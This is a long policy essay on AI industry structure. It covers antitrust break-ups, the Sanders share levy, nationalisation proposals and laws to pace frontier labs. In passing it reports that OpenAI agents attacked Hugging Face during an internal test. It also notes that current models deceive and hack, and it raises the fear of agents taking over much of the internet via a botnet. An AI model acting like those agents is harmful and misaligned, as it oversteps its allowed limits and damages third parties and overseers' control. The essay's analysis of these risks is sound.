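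The staff found that the deals required the labs to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's cloud, an arrangement the staff called "circular spending". The labs got discounted computing, while the cloud companies got shares, a portion of the labs' revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted, exclusive rights, and access to the labs' technology and financial data. The cloud companies had less formal control than one might expect from the size of their investments. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic reportedly carried no voting rights, and Microsoft had given up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024. Even so, internal documents showed that at least some of the companies thought a cloud company might eventually buy its partner outright.

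Most of the dangers the staff identified were possibilities. A cloud company might withhold computing from its partner's competitors. A lab might find it too expensive to change clouds. Most awkwardly, a cloud company might use a partner's confidential information to build competing products, since all three cloud companies also develop their own models, as the FTC noted when it released the report. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

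Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, put it more strongly in the agency's press release, warning that such partnerships can lock labs in and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". Ferguson (2025) disagreed with part of the report in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, and President Trump made him chairman the same month.

*Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) calls on regulators to make cloud companies unwind their stakes in AI labs, on grounds of financial contagion and competition. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and Alphabet reported about $28.7 billion in similar gains. These are paper gains, so a fall in the labs' value would reduce the cloud companies' profits just as they were losing the labs' business. The competition argument concerns Microsoft,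 which owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and can use its intellectual property until 2032. In emails that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, doubted that a breakthrough was near but feared that OpenAI would "ditch Azure for AWS", leaving Microsoft's cloud for Amazon's.

The emails are good evidence that Microsoft invested partly to protect its cloud business, but weaker evidence that the investment reduced competition, because the money helped OpenAI become a serious rival to Google. Such investments continue, with Anthropic selling shares privately to chip and cloud companies as part of its November listing.

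### What governments could order

Splitting a lab into competing labs would make sense if one lab had a monopoly on good models. None does at present, and the split would not reduce concentration in chips or cloud computing.

Narechania and Sitaraman would prefer to separate the cloud from the models and applications that run on it. They cite the Hepburn Act of 1906, which, with one exception, stopped American railways from carrying goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. A railway that owns no coal mine has no reason to delay any mine's coal. Such a rule is easy to enforce, because officials only have to check what a company owns.

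The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against concentrated power in technology, proposes several other ways to separate AI businesses. Its *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* includes options to keep cloud companies out of the market for AI models, to keep model companies out of other AI markets, and to stop chip designers from investing in labs. The institute also calls for closer scrutiny of mergers and partnerships, and for clear rules against companies favouring their own products.

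Unwinding shareholdings is a smaller step. The cloud company sells its shares in the lab, and both otherwise carry on as before. The sale would not cancel the lab's contract to buy computing from the cloud company, so a regulator that wanted the lab to be independent would have to deal with that contract too.

Equal-access duties would require a cloud company to accept all customers, publish its prices and treat its own lab like any other customer, without changing who owns the company. Violations are hard to prove. If Google's lab receives new chips in March and a competitor gets them in June, a regulator has to determine whether the delay was favouritism or an ordinary queue. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore consider these duties second best when used alone, but useful alongside separation, because an independent cloud company could still favour one customer over another.

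### Dividing Google

Google is a good test of these ideas because it works at every layer and owns part of Anthropic. Its lab, Google DeepMind, trains the Gemini models, which Google builds into its search engine and other products.

| Rule | What Google would give up | What it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company may not own the models and applications that run on its cloud | Google Cloud, probably with the chip designers | DeepMind and consumer products |
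| A cloud company may not develop AI models | Google Cloud or DeepMind, as it chose | Everything else |
| A model developer may not work in other AI markets | DeepMind | Chips, cloud and consumer products |
| A chip designer may not invest in an AI developer | The Anthropic shares or the chip business | Everything else |
| Cloud companies must sell their shares in independent labs | The Anthropic shares | Everything else |
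| A cloud company must treat all customers equally | Nothing | Everything |

Under the first rule, Google Cloud would become a separate company. The chip designers would probably go with it, because chips and cloud hardware may work better when one company designs both, and Narechania and Sitaraman would not require separating the two yet. DeepMind would then rent computing from the new company on the same terms as OpenAI and Anthropic. Before the split, someone would have to decide which data centres belonged to the cloud business and which to the search engine, and who inherited Google's $924 billion of purchase commitments.

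None of the separated companies would be a suitable owner of the Anthropic shares. If the cloud company held them, it would have a reason to favour Anthropic over other customers. If they stayed with DeepMind, one lab would own part of a competitor. The simplest solution is to sell them, which is easier now that Anthropic trades on the Nasdaq. However, a rushed sale could lower the price for other shareholders.

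The third rule would be harder on users. Google's search engine could still offer AI answers, but Google would have to buy the model from DeepMind or one of its rivals. DeepMind might also have to give up the Gemini chatbot, depending on whether the law treated a chatbot as a separate market. The same question would arise for ChatGPT and Claude.

### Would more rivals race harder?

A break-up could make AI more dangerous. If it created more labs, each would face more competition and perhaps have less money for safety research. Governments would have more companies to inspect, and an agreement to slow down would need more signatures.

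Suppose a lab wants to delay a model by a month for extra tests, and each rival has an independent 10% chance of overtaking it in that time. With three rivals, the chance that at least one overtakes it is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If a break-up raised the number of rivals to seven, the chance would be 52%. But smaller labs may also be slower. If the break-up halved each rival's chance to 5%, the combined chance would be 30%, only slightly higher than before. These numbers are invented, but the real disagreement is similarly about whether dividing the companies would slow each of them enough to make up for there being more of them.

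The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This pressure is also easier to respond to when there are few companies. When Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down together, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, and it is hard to imagine 20 chief executives doing that.

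Supporters of a break-up can reply that concentration has not prevented a race. The employees were describing an industry with only a handful of leading labs. Microsoft paid for much of OpenAI's early growth partly because it feared losing business to Amazon, so rivalry between two large companies helped finance frontier AI development. OpenAI's wealth also did not stop its agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

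This reply shows that a few labs are enough for a race. It doesn't show that more labs would make the race no worse.

A bolder reply is that competition makes products safer. The subscribers suing the four companies over the alleged agreement to slow down argue that a competitive market allows for responsibility, but that is a claim in a lawsuit, not a finding. Narechania and Sitaraman more cautiously suggest that competition might produce more accurate or more private applications, but say it is not certain to. Their reasoning works best for harms that customers notice, since someone whose chatbot leaks personal data can switch to another. Hugging Face was not the customer in OpenAI's test and could not protect itself by switching, so competition for customers gives a lab little reason to prevent that kind of accident.

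Nobody has divided a frontier lab and measured what happened to its safety work, so both sides are mostly arguing from incentives. Judged by incentives, the objection is strong against splitting one lab into two and much weaker against separating Google Cloud from DeepMind, which would leave the number of labs unchanged. Equal-access duties would leave every company whole, but they are meant to help new labs enter the market, so if they worked, more labs would compete at the frontier. Selling the Anthropic shares would create no new lab, though it might leave Anthropic more dependent on investors who want quick returns.

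### Where the investigations stand

As far as public reports show, no government had gone to court to break up a company because of its AI business by late November 2026. The US Justice Department came closest in its case against Google's search monopoly. It initially asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, but dropped that request in March 2025.

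American judges have been reluctant to break up technology companies even after finding a violation. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the online advertising market, and the Justice Department asked her to make Google sell its ad exchange. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that she refused on 2 September 2026, and instead ordered Google to make its tools work with a rival system and let publishers export their data, with six years of monitoring. Morgan's *Looking Ahead on US Antitrust Enforcement and Tech* (2026) reports that the judge in the Google search case cited potential competition from companies such as OpenAI when he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

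The American investigation closest to the antimonopoly argument is the FTC's investigation of Microsoft, opened in late 2024 to find out whether the company's licensing terms make it expensive to run Windows and Office on other companies' clouds. About a third of the agency's early questions were about AI, and it was concerned that the OpenAI investment had led Microsoft to drop its own competing projects, according to News Ghana's *US Regulators Intensify Microsoft Antitrust Probe Over Cloud Practices*, which relays a Bloomberg report. In early 2026 the FTC sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, and it also wanted to know how Microsoft bundles AI with its other software, as Sophia reported in *FTC ramps up scrutiny of Microsoft over AI, cloud practices, questions rivals*. *2 Microsoft Matters Could Help Shape AI Antitrust Outlook* (Kim, 2026) described new details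 of the investigation in July. The FTC has announced no charges, and many investigations end without any.

The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly concerns risks to consumers, not the structure of the industry (Deutscher, 2026, *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*).

Justice Department officials have worried more about AI companies working together than about their size. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the department's antitrust division, said in April that he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but would watch for unlawful collaboration, as Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported. The two antitrust agencies let a series of large AI deals through in the first half of 2026. Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* adds that the agencies are now watching deals in which a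 large company hires a start-up's staff and licenses its technology instead of buying the start-up.

European authorities have gone further in controlling what the companies do. In its first abuse-of-dominance case centred on AI, the European Commission imposed temporary measures on Meta. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority is investigating whether Microsoft has "strategic market status", which would let the regulator set rules for how the company treats customers and competitors. AI is among the issues in that investigation, according to *The £1,100 lock-in* (Adshead, 2026). Either case could lead to something like equal-access duties long before any company sells its cloud business.

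California's new law against monopolisation may offer American supporters of break-ups another route. It takes effect in 2027 and lets enforcers sue without relying on federal law.

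## The case for public ownership or control

A break-up would divide AI among more companies, but they would still be private. People who favour public control want the government to share in what AI companies earn, to have a say in what they build, or to secure their technology for national defence. Politicians often mix these aims, but each calls for a different arrangement.

If the aim is to share the gains from AI, the government needs shares or a tax but not voting rights, so managers can run the companies as before.

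If the aim is democratic authority over a dangerous technology, elected officials need the power to stop a training run or a release, through votes, board seats or legal orders. Receiving dividends would not give them that power.

A government concerned with national security wants to have the best models for its own forces and keep the weights away from rivals. It can try to do both through contracts or orders, without owning any shares. It also wants secrecy, which weakens democratic authority because voters can't judge a programme they know nothing about.

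Sharing the gains can also conflict with safety. A fund that depends on AI profits earns more when the labs increase their sales, but an official worried about accidents may want to limit them.

### The Sanders share levy

Sen. Bernie Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the public should share the wealth from AI and help decide what happens next. His reason is that the labs built their models from books, songs, code and conversations that millions of people created, mostly without asking or paying them. The Washington Free Beacon's *Bernie Sanders Proposes To Seize Half-Ownership of Large AI Firms* traces the idea to two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who proposed a tax on AI companies payable in shares. They left the rate to politicians, but wanted it high enough to give the public a voice and compensate workers and creators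 harmed by AI, and low enough not to crowd out much private investment.

Sanders chose 50% in the bill he introduced on 18 June 2026. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists it as S. 4825, with one sponsor and a referral to the Senate Finance Committee. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Like his bill to ban superintelligence, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

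Both supporters and critics have described the levy as half of a company's stock, which could mean two different things. Suppose a company has 100 shares. If it issues 50 new ones to the government, half the original number, the government owns 50 out of 150, or a third. To give the government half of the company, it has to issue 100 new shares.

| New shares for the government | Total shares | Government's stake |
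|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 33.3% |
| 100 | 200 | 50% |

Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more to the Treasury. The bill requires the Treasury to hold 50% of all shares immediately after the tax is paid, and every share it receives must be new. The bill's summary sets the tax at "50% of all outstanding equity interests", which a reader could take to mean only 50 new shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that opposes the bill, works through the same example and also gets 100.

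An investor who owned 10 of the original 100 shares would still own 10, but out of 200, so their stake would fall from 10% to 5%. If the company's total market value didn't change, $1,000 of Anthropic shares held through an index fund would then be worth about $500.

The tax would recur whenever a company issued new shares, although Sanders calls it "one-time". If the company above sold 20 new shares, it would have to give the government another 20 for free. The investors would own 8.3% of the company instead of 9.1%, so they would presumably offer less for the shares. Shares issued to staff as pay would count too, and AI companies issue a lot of them.

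The levy would reach far beyond the labs, applying to any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, computing hardware for AI, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Sanders's Senate office valued the fund at $7 trillion in June (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*), which implies that the companies covered were worth $14 trillion. Even at November prices, OpenAI and Anthropic would account for less than a quarter of that. OpenAI was valued at $1.25 trillion (Nairametrics, *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*, 2026), and Anthropic was worth at most $1.8 trillion on its first day of trading. Most of the fund would therefore consist of stakes in other businesses, probably mainly chip and cloud companies.

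Companies that combine AI with other businesses would first have to separate the two within 90 days. That is very little time for Google, which would have to detach its models, AI data centres and chips from its search engine.

### What half the votes could do

Sanders promised that the government would have the power to block harmful decisions. The bill has no veto clause, so this power would have to come from the government's shares. A seven-member commission would vote them and put as many of its representatives on each board as the votes allowed. The new shares must match the existing ones class by class, so if a founder holds shares with ten votes each, the government would hold an equal number of ten-vote shares.

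With half the votes, the commission could defeat anything that needs a majority. It could often pass measures by itself too, because some shareholders don't vote, and half of all shares would then be a majority of the votes cast. A one-third stake could reliably block only the rare decisions that need two-thirds. But shareholders don't vote on training runs, so to stop one, the commission would depend on its directors and on whether management needed the board's approval.

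Directors normally have to serve the company and its shareholders. The commission's directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the other shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for doing so.

A different clause would make the bill much less useful for safety. It bars the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. If the commission told every lab to delay its next model by three months, a shareholder could argue that it was violating this clause. Sanders said when he introduced the bill that the American people must be able to slow AI down. The commission might slow one lab, but labs usually complain that they can't slow down alone without falling behind.

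The president would nominate four commissioners from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists supplied by the Speaker of the House. One party often holds both posts, although Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan. The bill limits any party to four seats, and the president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

The fund might also struggle to make the promised payments. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American, but the fund would hold shares rather than cash. Under the bill, no payment could require it to sell them. Unless the companies paid very large dividends, the money would have to come from somewhere else. The LPE Project, a network of left-leaning legal scholars, published a defence of the levy that suggests selling some shares regularly or borrowing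 against them. But the fund would start with exactly half the votes, so regular sales would take it below half.

Sanders's office adds that if AI companies lose value, the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares; the fund would still bear half of any fall in the companies' value.

### Five per cent, or everything

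OpenAI has reportedly proposed a far smaller public stake, offering the government 5% of its shares, free of charge, through a new public wealth vehicle, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Other leading American AI companies would also contribute 5% each, and the vehicle would resemble the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil money and pays residents a dividend, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) reports that OpenAI first raised the idea more than a year earlier, and that President Trump said such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing".

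At OpenAI's November valuation, 5% would be worth $62.5 billion. If the vehicle paid out 5% of that a year, each American would get about $9 from OpenAI's contribution. The plan would share gains modestly, but a 5% holder couldn't outvote the other shareholders. The stake might even weaken public control. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), which described the talks as very preliminary, pointed out that the government would have a financial interest in its own decisions on whether to limit an OpenAI release.

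Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the government to confiscate the AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column published on the news site Zeteo on 30 October 2026, he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs shouldn't control. Many readers thought he was proposing a bailout, partly because France had paid industry huge sums for its nationalisations in the 1980s. Ackerman (2026) replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing. He sees nationalisation as a question of sovereignty and would use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

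Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that the AI boom will end badly and argues that if taxpayers rescue the companies, they should own them afterwards. A rescue would give the government something to bargain with, while seizing the companies without payment would face constitutional limits.

Ackerman's choice of law, the Defense Production Act, is also a poor fit for his politics. He objects to AI companies embedding themselves in the security state, but the act would put them under the control of the president, and probably of the Pentagon.

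### Control without ownership

The Pentagon had already threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic during a contract dispute in early 2026, according to a Fortune report quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly suggested that the law would let him make Anthropic hand over its technology on whatever terms the Pentagon wanted.

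Such an order would have left Anthropic's shareholders, directors and staff in place and given the public no shares or dividends, but it would have changed who decided how the Pentagon used the models. A lab limits what its models do partly through its terms of use, so an order of this kind can remove a safeguard as easily as impose one. That is a problem for people who want public control for the sake of safety.

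The Pentagon may have turned to the law because its contracts gave it little leverage. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, also by Ackerman, describes contracts worth up to $200 million each for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 85 times that maximum.

Some people in the industry took the threat as a warning that nationalisation might follow. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Kevin Roose, a technology journalist, who feared it was an "early dress rehearsal". Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, told his colleagues more crudely that an industry that takes white-collar jobs and snubs the military should expect to lose its technology to the state.

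### A single national or allied project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, anticipated some of this in 2024. He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 people in the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the United States needed a government-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people in every area. He expected the government to decide that it did. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* summarises his prediction as a government-directed consortium that the labs and the leading cloud companies would join voluntarily.

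So far he has been half right. Officials have discussed taking stakes in labs and have threatened to compel one, but no consortium exists. Sam Altman said in early 2026 that it might be better for the government to build AGI, though he didn't think that likely on the current trajectory. If a lab joined a consortium knowing that the president might be able to compel it, its decision would not be entirely voluntary.

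The safety argument for a single project is that it would end the race between American labs. If one organisation trained all the American frontier models, it could spend an extra month on tests without losing customers to a domestic rival. The race with China would continue and might get worse, which is why Barnett and Scher rated the danger of war under a US national project as high.

Deciding who should join a project is difficult. A project that included only the labs would still depend on the cloud companies for computing, which is why Aschenbrenner proposes a wider membership. Any capable lab left outside would have to stop frontier work, or the race would resume. An allied project would need the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC. Those governments could fairly ask for a say over the results, and each additional member would make secrets harder to keep.

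The weights could stay with the lab that trained them, under government security rules. This would disturb the companies least, but leave several sites for spies to target. The government could instead hold the only copies at one secure site and let the labs work there. A single site would be easier to guard, but it would also make it easier for a president to misuse the weights. In an allied project, members could encrypt the weights and divide the keys, so that no single country could run the newest model without the others. The scheme would fail if one member secretly kept an unencrypted copy, and the country hosting the data centre would have the best opportunity to do so.

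The gravest risk is that a small group captures the project. With sole control of the only frontier model and the state behind it, that group would have more power than any company's chief executive has now. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of authoritarian lock-in as high for this reason. A careful design would separate the people who run the project from the agencies that use its models. It would also give outside evaluators full access, require approval from a court or a congressional committee before any use against citizens, and prevent the president from dismissing the project's directors at will. A project run jointly by allied countries could also give each member a veto.

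All of these safeguards depend on outsiders finding out what happens inside the project. The leaders of a national security project always have a reason to keep outsiders away, and that reason is stronger in an emergency.

### The objections

Adam Thierer makes the broadest case against public ownership or control in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies outright, from "soft" nationalisation, which covers minority stakes and profit-sharing deals. He rejects both because he thinks they share the premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets.

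On innovation, he argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and that people find out through competition. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop. The American Action Forum adds that companies might start choosing suppliers for their connections to the White House. It also fears that government directors on every board would lead competitors to act alike, regardless of what the bill forbids.

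The argument is more convincing against a single project than against a 5% stake. A passive shareholder wouldn't choose research projects, just as Google's outside shareholders don't. The Sanders levy falls in between, because it would cost new investors money even if the commission never blocked anything. People who think AI development is already too fast won't consider a slower pace a loss.

Thierer also warns about threats to speech and freedom. Millions of people get answers from chatbots, so a government that can influence a model can influence what they read. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, supports public stakes but shares this worry and proposes safeguards. He would put the shares in a ring-fenced fund, separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI, cap or suspend the fund's votes, and deny the government any special power over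 model outputs. The companies would get no immunity from competition or liability law in return.

These safeguards answer much of the objection but give up public authority, because a fund that cannot vote cannot stop a training run. Kalash's terms are therefore acceptable to someone who wants shares for the money, but not to Sanders, who wants public control.

The government's mixed roles create another problem. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute notes that the government already buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them, and he doubts that it could stay neutral as an owner (quoted in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) describes the proposed stakes as closer to a shakedown, in which companies pay Trump to avoid attack.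 Sanders's commission would somewhat limit the president's control over the shares. OpenAI's offer might too, depending on who ran the investment vehicle.

*No One Can Control the Future* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, disputes Sanders's moral argument from collective knowledge. It argues that all inventors draw on earlier work and that "influence does not create ownership". The objection is fair, since Sanders's argument would justify taking half of almost any company. But it does not answer the case for public authority over AI, because people can want a say in whether a dangerous machine runs even if they did not help build it.

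Two practical objections concern money. Fortune (2026) called a stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". This objection applies to shares the government buys. It would buy none under the levy or OpenAI's offer, and Sanders's bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing company. Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect a levy to drive companies abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved its headquarters but kept its old shareholders or its American management, but it would do little about engineers who left to start a new lab in another country.

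The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders share Senator Bernie Sanders's aims, but in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* they argue that ownership would give the government the same interests as shareholders. If the fund owned half of Nvidia, its managers would have a strong reason to support chip sales. They cite Norway, whose dependence on oil companies has, in their view, held back its climate policy. To prevent this, the senator's bill would require directors to put public goals first, but voters who expected a cheque every year might object if a director delayed a profitable model.

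Schneier and his co-author would tax the companies to share the gains, and would also have public institutions build AI models that private ones must match or beat. Thierer also prefers broad taxes and general rules to ownership, so the left-wing and free-market critics are close on taxation, at least. The public models are the weaker half of the plan. Switzerland has built one, Apertus, but its admirers concede that it doesn't seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A public model that far behind might push the labs to be more open about their training data, but it wouldn't give officials any say over what the labs train next.

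## The case for slowing the companies by law without restructuring them

Officials can influence what a lab trains next without owning it. A law can require the lab to undergo tests, wait or stop, while leaving its shareholders, managers and staff in place. Several of the best-known supporters of this approach run labs, so they know the technology well and have an obvious interest in the outcome.

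### Why keep the labs?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because labs are using it to build the next generation. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

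He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Current models can deceive people and hack computers, so researchers can study those failures directly. He believes an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical levels of capability, would greatly reduce the risk.

The work needs people who have trained frontier models, access to unreleased models, and many chips. The labs already have all three, and a law that dissolved the labs would scatter them. This is a good argument against dissolving a lab and a fairly good one against splitting one in two. It is a weak argument against public control or against separating Google Cloud from DeepMind, because the research teams could stay together under a new owner. Skilled staff also don't guarantee care, since OpenAI had plenty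 of them in July and still took nearly two weeks to notice the breach.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) added that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if it no longer believed that.

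The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making AI safe will probably take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. Rep. Greg Casar answered the November essay by renewing his call for a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

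Much of the dispute over whether to pace AI development or halt it is about how long it will take to learn to control these systems. Pacing might be enough if Amodei's figure of a year or two is right, but a law that delays each model by a few months would be far from enough if the work takes decades, as Barnett and Scher say it might.

### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, has 1,386 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

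Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, said that nobody is willing to stop unilaterally. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the lab Safe Superintelligence, thinks pacing can work only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

The number of signatures is much better evidence of concern inside the labs than the few names behind the Sanders and Casar bill. But the request is mild, and signers who want the option to slow down may never want to use it.

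### Following one model through the rules

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for a federal law. Imagine that a lab is about to train a new frontier model.

Before training a model and again before using it internally, the lab would have to assess the risks, including whether its security is good enough and whether the model might behave in unintended ways. It would also have to disclose serious incidents. This goes beyond the state laws that Business Standard describes, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a rule that applied only at public release would have come too late.

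A company that writes its own risk assessment can understate the risks. Zvi doubts that anyone can design a reporting requirement that Meta or xAI would find hard to game, and points out that Anthropic already has one safety document for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. He wants independent auditors to check the reports, though someone would then have to decide what counts as passing.

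The next step is testing by a government agency or government-licensed private testers. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile column, lists what the testers would look for: dangers in biology and cybersecurity, loss of control, and other threats to national security. The testers would also try to break through the lab's protection of its weights and secret methods.

If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block the release. It could also block further training or internal use, which matters more if the greatest danger is a model that helps to build its successor. Amodei would bind officials to a defined administrative process, which they need because a government that had just quarrelled with a lab over a military contract might retaliate by finding fault with its next model. Lifland supports the power to block models but expects decisions to be disputed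 under any process, because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. He would still rather have flawed officials make those decisions than let companies judge their own products.

Independent evaluators would work inside the lab throughout, with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his claim that evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its own rules. They could also reassure rivals, who otherwise can't tell whether a lab has kept a promise to slow down.

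Six researchers from METR have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, and OpenAI has made the same commitment. Zvi reports that the labs give evaluators less than an employee's access, partly to protect intellectual property. A law could settle how much access evaluators get by listing what a lab must show them.

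### Limits on capability

The remaining principles would limit the pace itself. A law could cap the computing power a lab uses to improve AI, or block models that reach a certain level of capability until the lab's safety and security have improved to match. Lifland prefers the first method. Amodei prefers the second and would let an agency choose the levels. Inspectors can measure computing power more easily than danger, but researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of chips. A capability threshold addresses the danger directly, but works only if the tests can detect it.

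Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. The proposal calls for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Society could raise these limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that even an AI that shares human aims might be beyond human control if people can't understand it. To pass each threshold, a lab would have to show that it has sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

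To measure capability, they suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A perplexity of 10 means the model's average uncertainty about the next word equals that of a choice among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure, some of which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A lab could therefore make a model much better at planning an attack while its perplexity barely changed. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

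OpenAI's essay doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces. The idea has a precedent in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year.

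The two companies differ most over who decides. Altman and Brockman want shared standards but give governments no specific role, while Amodei wants a law. OpenAI's leaders write that they paused training in September at "a real competitive cost", and that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Their complaint is a good argument for Amodei's position, because a voluntary standard does not bind a lab that refuses to join.

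### The waiting period

Amodei's most original proposal is a legally required delay between finishing a model and using it to build a better one. The delay would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. During the delay, the lab could use the model for safety and security research. Anthropic has a voluntary 14-day version.

Suppose a lab produces a new generation every 180 days, and suppose each generation is so important to the next that no useful work can start without it. A 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to 270 days, and the lab would produce a third fewer generations a year. If AI later shortened the basic cycle to 60 days, the same wait would have a much greater effect:

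| Waiting period | A 180-day cycle becomes | Fewer generations a year | A 60-day cycle becomes | Fewer generations a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 194 days | 7% | 74 days | 19% |
| 60 days | 240 days | 25% | 120 days | 50% |
| 90 days | 270 days | 33% | 150 days | 60% |

Under this assumption, a 90-day wait would limit a lab to about four generations a year, however fast AI became at research. This is why Amodei calls the wait a speed limit.

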